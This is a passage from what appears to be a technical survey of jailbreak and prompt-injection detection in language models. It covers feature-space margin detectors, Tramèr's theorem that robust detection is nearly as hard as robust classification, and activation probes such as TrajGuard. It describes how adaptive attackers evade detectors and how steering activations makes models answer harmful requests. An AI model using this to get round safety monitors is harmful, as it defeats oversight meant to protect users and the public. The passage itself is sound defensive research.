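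Every adversarial picture had a smaller margin, the distance to the nearest decision boundary in feature space, than any unaltered picture in the dataset, so a threshold on the margin caught all of them. One picture had a margin of 2.494, and its adversarial version had a margin of 0.0001. For 78.3% of test pictures, the nearest boundary was farther away than the convex hull. The first test picture, a cat, was 0.51 from the hull and 2.55 from the boundary with "bird". The threshold works only in feature space, because unaltered pictures often lie very close to a boundary when distance is measured in pixels.

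Some unaltered pictures had fairly small margins too. One showing a bird between parallel wires had a margin of 0.37, and editing out the wires raised it to 1.23. Many of the pictures close to a boundary and far from the hull had also confused people in earlier experiments. A small margin can therefore indicate that an input is ambiguous, even if nobody has tampered with it.

The adversarial images probably lie extremely close to the boundary because the methods that produced them search for the smallest change that alters the label. Yousefzadeh warns that it may be possible to design adversarial images that stay far from both the boundary and the hull.

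CIFAR-10 has ten separate classes, such as cats and airplanes, and few photographs show something halfway between two of them. A chatbot's safety classifier, by contrast, often has a boundary that separates requests about the same subject, where many legitimate requests resemble harmful ones.

### Prompts between harmless and harmful

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) offers the clearest parallel in a language model. JBShield is an earlier feature-space detector for jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar showed that attackers who know how it works can often evade it. They then looked for traces in the prompts that had evaded it that a better detector could use.

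They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and calculated a direction separating the two groups' activations at three layers of Llama-3-8B. Earlier work had linked such a direction to refusal. For each new prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations of the last five tokens at each layer, which gives 15 numbers.

At layer 18, harmless prompts had readings on one side of zero and harmful prompts had readings on the other. Adversarial prompts had readings in a narrow zone around zero, where few ordinary prompts of either kind fell. By layer 32, the last layer, the adversarial readings had moved toward those of harmful prompts. Ordinary prompts had much more consistent readings from layer to layer. A detector that reads several layers can therefore look for inconsistent readings across layers as well as readings near zero.

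The new detector measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and flags the prompt if both distances are large. It is designed to find prompts that resemble neither group. Plainly worded harmful prompts do not normally trigger it, so a developer would still need a harm probe or the model's own refusals to stop them.

The test used 100 harmless prompts, 100 ordinary harmful prompts and 164 of the adversarial prompts. The median distance was 2.7 for each of the first two groups and 7.1 for the adversarial prompts. The detector's AUROC was 0.99. It caught all the adversarial prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81% of them at a 1% rate. Alarms on ordinary harmful prompts counted as false alarms.

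The detector's success is consistent with the earlier argument about distance in high dimensions, because the detector uses only 15 numbers, all related to refusal. In the earlier worked example, a shift of four standard deviations along one direction was detectable only 7% of the time among 4,096 features, but it would be detectable about 71% of the time among 15.

Derya and Sunar also tested attackers who knew every detail of the new detector. They succeeded on 7% of prompts at best, using about 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. Most attempts probably failed because the attackers' two aims conflicted. The changes that stopped the model from refusing also moved the readings away from those of harmless prompts. The attackers succeeded on requests whose features were close to the harmless group from the start, where the conflict was weakest.

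The conclusion is limited because the experiments covered only one model and all the harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The zone around zero may have been almost empty because the test included no borderline requests, which could well have fallen there. On nine other kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts each, the detector caught at least 96% of the prompts in six kinds but only 58% in a kind written in fluent, natural language. Derya and Sunar attribute the lower rate to features that lie close to those of harmless prompts.

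### Jailbreaks as a third state

Vision-language models, which accept pictures along with text, offer stronger evidence that jailbreaks can occupy a region of their own. Adding a picture, even a blank one, to a harmful question can make such a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 3,000 benign pairs of text and picture with 7,290 pairs whose text was openly harmful. They split the harmful pairs by whether the model refused or answered, and recorded the activations at the last token of each input.

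Benign inputs, refused harmful inputs and answered harmful inputs formed separate groups in all three models studied. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, one axis separated benign inputs from harmful ones, and the other separated refused inputs from answered ones. Linear classifiers distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about the risks or the law, which suggests that the models had detected the harm but failed to refuse.

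A further experiment supports the idea that the difference in activations between refused and answered inputs affects whether a model refuses. The researchers moved the activations of refused inputs along the direction from the refused group to the answered group, and one model then gave harmful answers to 68% to 80% of them. Ermellino and colleagues had also shifted activations, but they only reran their probe afterward and did not examine the model's responses.

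These jailbreaks cross the boundary between refusing and answering, but their margin on a probe for harm is not small, because their text still looks harmful and their features are far from those of benign inputs. That distance may be partly due to the data, since the benign and harmful pairs came from different collections with different kinds of pictures. The experiment also did not include harmless questions on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

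Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that jailbreaks and benign prompts produce separable activations in eight text models, including base models, instruction-tuned models, and one whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse. They stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array of prompts, tokens and features, then used a standard decomposition to reduce each prompt to 20 numbers per layer. From these numbers, a small classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt well in every model, starting in the early layers.

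One experiment used this signal to block jailbreaks in the Llama model without refusals. The system skipped any layer that the classifier judged more than 70% likely to carry a jailbreak. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 no longer produced a harmful answer, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still received a normal one. The 78 include cases in which skipping layers merely made the output incoherent, so the figure is not a detection rate.

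Most of the jailbreaks in this test openly told the model to play a character or ignore its safety rules, so their wording alone might have been enough to detect them. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test prompts produced by automated search. They suggest that some of the 22 failures had effects spread over many layers, without a strong signal in any one of them. Such a prompt would fall on the benign side of every layer's threshold by a small margin, so the system would treat it as normal.

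### Why other studies find jailbreaks among harmless prompts

Other researchers report that jailbreaks blend in with harmless prompts. Both findings can be true of the same prompts, because a prompt can look ordinary along one direction and unusual along another. Suppose that two features have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and that the groups have these averages:

- harmless prompts: (0, 0)
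- plainly harmful prompts: (4, 0)
- jailbreaks: (1, 5)

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that uses the first feature catches only 9% of the jailbreaks, so they appear to blend in. A detector that uses the second feature catches more than 99%. But if borderline requests also averaged 5 on the second feature, that detector would flag nearly all of them too.

#### Layers and tokens

Whether closeness to the boundary gives an input away can depend on the layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks that lie between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 5 and move toward the harmful group by layer 15, though some stay near the harmless group. This matches the movement that Derya and Sunar observed.

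Later layers are not always better, though. Nikolenko and colleagues found that their entropy signal was strongest between about 50% and 85% of the way through each model. On Gemma, the AUROC of one measure of the entropy's trend fell from 0.796 in that range to 0.458 at the final layer. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that jailbreaks resembled benign prompts more closely in the middle layers. A developer therefore cannot assume that one depth suits every model and signal.

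The results may also depend on which token is measured. Ball and colleagues reported that successful jailbreaks look less harmful at the end of the user's instruction. Wei and colleagues used the last token of the whole input, where the activations also reflect whether the model is about to refuse. This may be why refused and answered inputs were so easy to separate there. That separation does not show that a detector could distinguish answered harmful requests from answered harmless ones, which it must do to catch jailbreaks.

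#### The kind of jailbreak

Wei and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to earlier studies' use of inputs whose harmful content is only in the picture. Those studies concluded that pictures prevent a model from recognising harm. But rewriting the text to sound harmless may itself cause the failure, and a picture cannot easily convey an abstract harm such as fraud. Wei and colleagues kept the text openly harmful, which removed this ambiguity but also made the inputs easier to separate from benign ones. Their result is therefore weak evidence about requests whose wording hides the aim.

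Text jailbreaks vary in a similar way. He et al. converted the activations of jailbreak prompts into the words those activations made likely. Some prompts produced nearly the same words as safe prompts, while others still made refusal words very likely. In a study that mixes the two kinds, jailbreaks can form a separate group, overlap with other prompts, or do both, depending on the proportions.

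#### The harmless prompts used for comparison

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, mapped seven families of jailbreak and four sets of benign prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including those from XSTest. The researchers caution that these three-dimensional maps alone cannot establish whether a shared safety direction exists in the full feature space. Still, the maps illustrate why it is doubtful that jailbreaks share a single region, and why adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous can fill a gap that looked empty.

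The entropy signal also failed when the benign prompts resembled harmful ones in style. Nikolenko and colleagues therefore describe the signal as relative to a chosen set of benign prompts, not as an absolute measure of malicious content.

#### Adaptive attackers

Most of these studies measured where existing jailbreaks lie, and the people who wrote those jailbreaks had no reason to avoid an empty zone. Nikolenko and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about their method of removing the jailbreak-related shift and report that few attacks succeeded, but they were testing the defence rather than whether the three groups stay separate. The 7% success rate in the JBShield study is the most direct evidence that an attacker may struggle to leave such a zone. But it comes from one model and one general type of attack, and Derya and Sunar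 note that other attacks have defeated Mahalanobis detectors that use raw activations.

### How empty the zone has to be

A small margin is useful evidence that an input is adversarial only if the share of adversarial inputs that fall near the boundary is much larger than the share of legitimate inputs that do. The ratio of these two shares measures how strong the evidence is. If both shares are 20%, the ratio is 1, and a small margin doesn't help distinguish adversarial inputs from legitimate ones, no matter how unstable the classifier's verdict is.

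The required ratio depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose again that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, all harmful requests are adversarial, and half of them fall in a zone near the boundary. A million requests would then include 50 adversarial inputs in the zone. The table shows how the value of an alarm depends on the number of harmless requests in the zone.

| Share of harmless requests in the zone | Harmless requests in the zone | Alarms that are correct |
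|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 201 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 5 in 6 |

The CIFAR-10 result comes fairly close to the conditions in the lower half of the table. None of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures was as close to a boundary as the adversarial ones, so the true share of such pictures is probably below 0.03%. (When an event never occurs in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.)

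The language-model tests are much too small to support a similar claim. A test on 100 harmless prompts could produce no false alarms even if the true rate were 3%. If Derya and Sunar's detector kept its 1% false-alarm rate and 81% detection rate on the million requests above, about 1 alarm in 124 would be correct. That could be good enough for choosing which requests a slower classifier should check, but not for blocking requests automatically.

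The average share can also hide large differences between subjects. Few requests about recipes or holiday plans resemble harmful ones, so one near the boundary might deserve a second look. In cybersecurity, legitimate and harmful requests are so alike that the same margin is much weaker evidence. A developer would have to count legitimate requests near the boundary separately for each subject to find out whether a margin alarm is worth using.

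## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

When an attacker can make only changes of limited size, detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to flag them. If detection were much easier, a developer could keep an imperfect safety classifier and add a detector for the inputs that fool it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that withstands every change of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change of size ε/2, although the classifier may be extremely slow. The converse also holds, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. The theorem covers every detector whose output depends only on the input, including those that use a model's features.

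### Detecting errors and correcting them

Engineers have long known a similar result about sending data over noisy lines. In the three-bit repetition code, the sender transmits 000 for a zero and 111 for a one, and noise may flip bits. A receiver that only detects errors accepts 000 and 111 and rejects the other six words. A receiver that corrects errors picks whichever of 000 and 111 differs from the received word in fewer bits. The table shows the results when the sender transmits 000.

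| Flipped bits | Received word | Detecting receiver | Correcting receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | accepts 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | rejects | 000 |
| 2 | 011 | rejects | 111 (wrong) |
| 3 | 111 | accepts 111 (wrong) | 111 (wrong) |

The detecting receiver can handle two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid word into the other. The correcting receiver can handle only one, because two flips leave the received word closer to the wrong valid word than to the right one. In Tramèr's theorem, ordinary inputs correspond to the valid words and the attacker's changes to the noise that flips bits.

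### Robust risk with and without rejection

Tramèr uses "detector" for a complete system that either labels an input or rejects it. A safety classifier combined with a feature-space detector is such a system, with the outputs "harmful", "harmless" and "reject".

Let x be a random ordinary input, y its correct label, and d a measure of the distance between inputs. The ordinary risk of a system f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y. For a classifier that cannot reject, the robust risk at distance ε is

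P[some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y]

An input therefore counts as a failure if even one changed version of it, among all those within distance ε, gets the wrong label. For a system that can reject, the robust risk with detection is

P[f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ∉ {y, reject}]

Rejecting a changed input counts as a success, but rejecting an unchanged one counts as an error, since otherwise a system could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

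These definitions imply a limit on robustness near the decision boundary. In the two-feature example, the harmful request C and the harmless request D are 0.14 apart. Suppose an attacker can move a request's features by up to 0.2. If a system labels both requests correctly, the attacker can move C to D's position, where the system labels it "harmless", so the system fails on C. If the system rejects everything at D's position to prevent this, it fails on D, which is an ordinary request. No system can be robust on both of two ordinary inputs that have different labels and lie within ε of each other.

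### The proof

Suppose that a detector has a robust risk of β at distance ε. Tramèr builds a classifier from it as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂, which an attacker may have changed. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and copy its label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

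Suppose the detector is robust on an ordinary input x, and an attacker changes x into some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an input the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

The search may find a different input x′ instead. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

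d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x. Within that distance, the detector either rejects an input or gives it x's correct label. It did not reject x′, so the copied label is correct. The new classifier can fail only on inputs for which the detector was not robust, so its robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β. Its ordinary risk is no higher than the detector's, because it repeats every label the detector gives.

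In the repetition code, the words one flip away from 001 are 000, 011 and 101. The detecting receiver accepts only 000 among these, so the classifier outputs 000. If the sender transmitted 000 and two flips turned it into 011, the only acceptable neighbour is 111, so the classifier outputs the wrong word. The guarantee therefore cannot extend from one flip to two.

### The converse and its cost

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be used to build a detector. The detector runs the classifier on an input and searches within ε/2 for an input that the classifier labels differently. If there is one, the detector rejects the original input. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label.

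Suppose an attacker changes x into an x̂ within distance ε, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier mislabels it and is not robust within ε/2 of x.

This detector rejects every input within ε/2 of the decision boundary, including unaltered ones, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model for CIFAR-10 pictures on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures, but only 75.3% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 (eight of its 255 brightness steps). The detector built from this model would withstand changes of up to 16/255 on about 75% of pictures, but it would also label only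 about 75% of unaltered pictures correctly. It would reject most of the remaining 18% that the model alone gets right. For a safety classifier, the rejected inputs would include many borderline requests.

Tramèr states the converse for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, which does not always exist. For example, if distance is the number of changed words, no text lies halfway between two texts that differ by one word. The first half of the theorem needs no such point because it uses only the triangle inequality.

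### A check on fourteen published detectors

Researchers had studied robust classifiers much more thoroughly than robust detectors, so Tramèr used the theorem to judge whether claims about detectors were plausible. For each of 14 published detectors, he calculated the robust accuracy that its results implied for a classifier at half the distance, and compared it with the accuracy of the best robust classifier he knew of.

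Most of the detector papers did not report robust risk directly, so for those Tramèr added up three error rates: the share of adversarial inputs missed, the share of ordinary inputs flagged, and the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. One detector, published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021, missed at most 19% of adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures, flagged at most 20% of ordinary ones, and worked with a classifier that had a 5% error rate. Its robust accuracy was therefore at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56%, and could be higher because the sum may count some pictures twice.

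The table shows this detector and three others tested on CIFAR-10. One is the Mahalanobis detector described earlier, which Lee and colleagues (2018) designed for image networks. The other two are from Miller and colleagues (2019) and Roth and colleagues (2019). "Total" is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures.

| Detector | Largest change | Implied accuracy at half that change | Best classifier at half that change |
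|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2.9 total | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | 4.0 total | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier 2 to 74 percentage points better than any known. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two exceptions. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

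The largest excess came from Raghuram and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, which allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can replace one digit with another, so no detector could achieve the robust accuracy of at least 74% that the results implied.

The Mahalanobis detector's figure implies at least 81% accuracy against changes of up to 10/255. Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, but the best model in Bunzel's list still has 75.3% accuracy, even against smaller changes.

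Many of the papers had tested only a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. Someone who claimed only to detect those attacks made no mathematical error, but the check shows how far such a result can be from robustness.

#### Whether a slow classifier would be a breakthrough

The classifier in the proof has to search everything near an input, which is impractical for a neural network, so it is useful mainly as an argument. A supporter of detection could reply that slow robust classifiers may be easy to build, and that a detector that implies one would then be unremarkable.

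Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited more by data than by computing power. Networks trained on adversarial inputs (adversarial training) can already classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but they make errors on new images. His construction uses no additional training data, so it should not overcome that limit. He acknowledges that nobody has proved extra computation cannot help.

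*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who computes more after seeing the input is provably more robust than any fixed model with the same training budget. The task is artificial, and it involves generating answers instead of choosing labels. The result doesn't affect the theorem, but it gives some reason to doubt that a slow robust classifier must be as hard to find as a fast one.

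#### Defences with proofs

Certified defences mathematically guarantee that no change up to a given size will succeed, so their figures do not depend on the quality of an attack. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and the detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. At twice those sizes, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

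This is almost exactly the theorem's factor of two. Tramèr gives the match less weight than it might seem to deserve, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. With enough of it, one could check every possible change to a picture, so a slow classifier with a much better guarantee would not have been surprising.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Robust risk depends on the worst allowed change to each input, while testing with a fixed attack covers only one or a few changes per input. Suppose that every input has 1,000 possible changed versions and that the detector misses each version independently with a probability of 0.1%. Testing one version of each input would give a detection rate of 99.9%. But the probability that the detector catches all 1,000 versions of an input is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its robust risk is about 63%. A real image has far more than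 1,000 changed versions, though a detector's errors on them are not independent.

The same detector can therefore look excellent against an attacker who is unaware of it but poor against an adaptive one, as it did in Borji's test of the Mahalanobis detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had tested ten detectors for altered images and defeated all of them once the attacker knew of the detector. The properties that researchers had thought characteristic of adversarial inputs were therefore not intrinsic to them. Later work found the same weakness in detectors that use language-model activations, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

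An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows about the detector, can also be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues ran such tests on their detector, but Tramèr found the results implausible and concluded that a stronger attack would probably succeed. NIST, the US standards institute, advises researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. It adds that this is difficult and slow, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be.

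### Applying the theorem to requests in words

NIST's taxonomy cites Tramèr's result as showing that detecting adversarial inputs is equivalent to robust classification, but it doesn't mention the distance, the factor of two or the computing time. These conditions matter a great deal for a chatbot's safety classifier.

#### The missing distance

The theorem applies to text once someone chooses a distance between texts. *CERT-ED* (2024), which describes text classifiers with guaranteed robustness, uses edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. With this distance, a detector robust to any four edits would yield a classifier robust to any two.

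But edit distance is a poor measure of whether two requests ask for the same thing. Changing "Which mushrooms are safe to eat?" to "Which mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" takes one edit and reverses the question, while rewording it as "What kinds of edible fungi exist?" replaces every word and keeps the meaning. *perturber* (2026), a paper on software that rewords prompts, compared several measures on 313 pairs of texts. The rank correlation between edit distance and a language model's judgment of whether the texts meant the same thing was only −0.37. Embedding similarity did better, at 0.57, but that is still far from reliable. Because the software aims to preserve meaning, the pairs may have varied too little in meaning to produce high correlations.

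*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) measures rewordings by combining similarity of meaning, the increase in perplexity and the number of new grammatical errors. This combination may describe a rewording well, but it need not satisfy the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives an example from images, where some attackers cover part of a picture with a patch. Two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch could make, so patch size violates the triangle inequality.

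In principle, a perfect test of whether two requests have the same aim could replace distance, and the argument would then work without the factor of two. If a detector withstood every rewording of a request, a classifier could search for any rewording that the detector accepts and give the original request that rewording's label. But reliably recognising the aim of a request is already most of what a safety classifier has to do.

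An attacker also doesn't have to start from any particular request. Rando and colleagues explain that a limit on changes makes sense for images because the correct label depends on the original picture, and replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. But a chatbot should never give certain kinds of help, whatever the original request was, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the wording. Gluch and colleagues note that Tramèr's reduction does not apply to their setting, where attackers can submit arbitrary inputs and both sides have limited computing power.

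Robust detection may be easier than robust classification against a different kind of attacker. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers attackers who can move an input any distance in feature space, but only along a few randomly chosen directions. These attackers defeat every classifier that has to label all inputs, but a classifier that may answer "don't know" can withstand them if the classes are well separated in feature space. A random direction seldom leads from one class into the middle of another, and the classifier can reject inputs that land between classes. Borderline requests would undermine this defence because they make the classes poorly separated.

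Some limits on detection don't depend on perturbation distance. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

#### Worst cases and typical misuse

Robust risk counts a request as a failure if some rewording of it would evade detection, even if nobody would find that rewording. WildGuard detects 99.6% of plainly worded harmful requests, but its robust risk could be very high. The detection rate is still useful because most people who misuse a chatbot do not search for the worst case.

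Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. Which matters more depends on the harm. Stopping 95% of attempts removes most of the problem if each success does limited damage, but the remaining 5% matters most if a single success could be catastrophic. People seeking that kind of help may also be unusually persistent. In its discussion of testing, NIST similarly argues that even where perfect robustness is impossible, closing off many lines of attack can raise the effort required beyond what most attackers can manage.

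#### Detectors with more information

The theorem compares a detector with a classifier that receives the same information. If the detector also receives the user's earlier requests, the classifier in the proof must receive them too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that uses those earlier requests to succeed where every classifier of a single request fails.

A filter that checks the model's reply has such an advantage, because the reply contains the harmful details even when an attacker has hidden the aim of the request. Monitoring a user's activity over time and verifying their identity add information that rewording a single request does not change. An attacker may be able to manipulate some of these sources too, for example by spreading a task over several accounts, but that is a different problem from moving one input across a boundary.

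Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, give the defender extra information by letting it see all the unlabelled test images, including the altered ones, before choosing a classifier. The classifier then rejects images near its decision boundary, as in Tramèr's converse. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, this reached a robust accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. In theory, combining rejection with access to the test images can tolerate changes three times as large as access alone, although the method is not guaranteed to find a suitable classifier.

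## What defenders can change

Developers can reduce many of the misses and false alarms described so far, even if no detector stops every rewording. Most remedies address only one weakness, so developers usually combine several.

### Training on close matches

A harm probe learns whatever separates its training examples. Suppose one feature measures how dangerous a request's subject is and another measures how harmful the requested action is. On average, harmful requests are at (3, 1), everyday requests at (0, 0), and legitimate requests from security professionals at (3, 0). If a developer trains the probe on harmful and everyday requests and uses the difference between their averages as the harm direction, that direction is w = (3, 1). The average scores are 10 for harmful requests, 0 for everyday requests and 9 for the professionals' requests, so a threshold of 5 blocks most requests from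 the professionals.

Training on harmful and professional requests instead gives w = (0, 1), with an average score of 1 for harmful requests and 0 for each of the other two groups. A threshold of 0.5 now separates harmful requests from both. However, the margin of the average harmful request falls from 1.58 to 0.5, so a smaller change in its features can move it across the boundary. Training on matched examples brings the boundary closer to the one the policy intends, but it does not increase the distance between harmful and professional requests in feature space.

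Schwarz's classifiers improved greatly after training on matched pairs, and the approach also works for detecting instructions planted by a prompt injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies six open models acting as agents in four simulated applications, including banking and travel booking. The standard training data came only from attacked conversations, and the steps before and after the injection served as harmless examples. On the standard test, a classifier that used only seven numbers about the conversation, such as its length and the current step, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

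Kale and Vishwanath added harmless examples, some showing the same step of the same task without the injection and others showing a notice in the format of an attack. They also added attacks in plain text, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

| Text the agent had just read | Familiar applications: standard | Familiar applications: matched | New applications: standard | New applications: matched |
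|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in an attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Part of the improvement comes from fitting the probe differently, which alone lowered the first figure from 80% to 59%. How closely the clean steps match the attacks also matters. In a separate comparison, adding clean steps from the same points in the conversation as the attacks cut false alarms on such steps from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number from other points cut them only to 45%.

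How much a developer gains from the new probe depends on the threshold. If 1% of the texts that an agent reads carry an attack, the standard probe at its default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million texts to a slower second check, while the new probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, the second check would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the new one.

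With a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal texts in the training applications, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, but a probe fitted the same way without the added examples caught 91%. In new applications, with the threshold set on their own normal traffic, the new probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who knew about the probe.

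The same kind of shortcut affects probes that score text as it arrives. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes false alarms on harmless biology questions, triggered by single technical terms. The paper reports that training the probe to require evidence from several passages reduced false alarms. A probe trained this way might miss harm that appears in only one short passage.

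### Requests unlike the training data

No training set covers every kind of request, so a boundary's accuracy on unfamiliar requests also matters. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compares two ways of drawing the boundary on nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. One compares a prompt's distance from the average safe prompt with its distance from the average unsafe one. The other fits a linear boundary to the training labels. Both combine results from every layer. The table gives their AUROCs on three difficult benchmarks, which include real users' messages.

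| Difficult benchmarks | Class averages | Optimised boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| Each left out of training in turn | 0.837 | 0.825 |

The optimised boundary seems to fit differences specific to the training benchmarks. The gap between its average scores for safe and unsafe prompts, in units of their spread, fell from 2.8 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the one left out. For a boundary based on class averages, the gap fell only from 1.05 to 0.96.

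Class averages have only a small advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, however. At a 5% false-alarm rate, both methods missed most unsafe prompts. Class averages caught 37.5% of them, and the optimised boundary caught 33.8%.

Combining layers helped more at low false-alarm rates than the increase in AUROC suggests. On benchmarks included in training, Sim and Park raised the AUROC from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955 for their full method. At a 3% false-alarm rate, detection rose from 56% to 64%.

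Defenders can also change the text the model processes just before the probe takes its reading. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a 29-token instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, and took the reading at its end. The system then discarded the instruction, so the reply stayed the same. David and Fomin work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

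When probes were tested on datasets they weren't trained on, instructing the model to classify the prompt raised the average AUROC by about 0.04 on a Llama model and 0.03 on a Gemma model, but by only 0.006 on a Qwen model whose probe already worked well. Asking the model to choose between the labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so the act of classifying seems to matter more than the named categories, at least for ranking prompts. Naming the real categories did improve detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

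### Reading the reply as well as the request

A disguised request can still lead to an openly harmful reply, and a model's activations can reveal this as it writes. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tracked the activations of open models as they answered jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, the activations often overlapped with those for harmless prompts, but they moved toward those for openly harmful requests as the model wrote its reply.

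TrajGuard uses this movement to detect jailbreaks. At each new token, it computes

r = d(harmless) − d(harmful)

where the two terms are Mahalanobis distances from the average activations for harmless and harmful instructions. A positive r means that the activations are closer to the harmful group. The detector averages r over eight layers and smooths it over recent tokens. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses, and a language model reads the request and the partial reply to decide whether to stop.

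Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models. The average success rate fell from 65% to 5%, which they describe as a 95% defence rate. About a third of the attempts failed without any defence, so TrajGuard stopped about 92% of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

On one model, TrajGuard increased wrongful refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts by 1.5 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 added 8.4 points and Qwen3Guard 12.4, but both checked only the request. In a further test, removing the second-stage judge raised TrajGuard's added false alarms from 1 point to 18.4, so the distances alone were a poor basis for blocking.

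Reading the reply also takes time. On average, TrajGuard intervened after 18 to 86 tokens, depending on the kind of jailbreak, so a user could see the start of a harmful answer unless the developer delays the output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence might steer the activations to evade it.

#### A probe that follows the conversation

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI describe a probe they built for Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. It updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so each score also reflects earlier messages.

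The probe was trained on more than a million passages from agents' conversations, each with its own label. If a user asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, the request is labeled "harmful" and the refusal is labeled "harmless". A single label for the whole conversation would have trained the probe to treat both alike.

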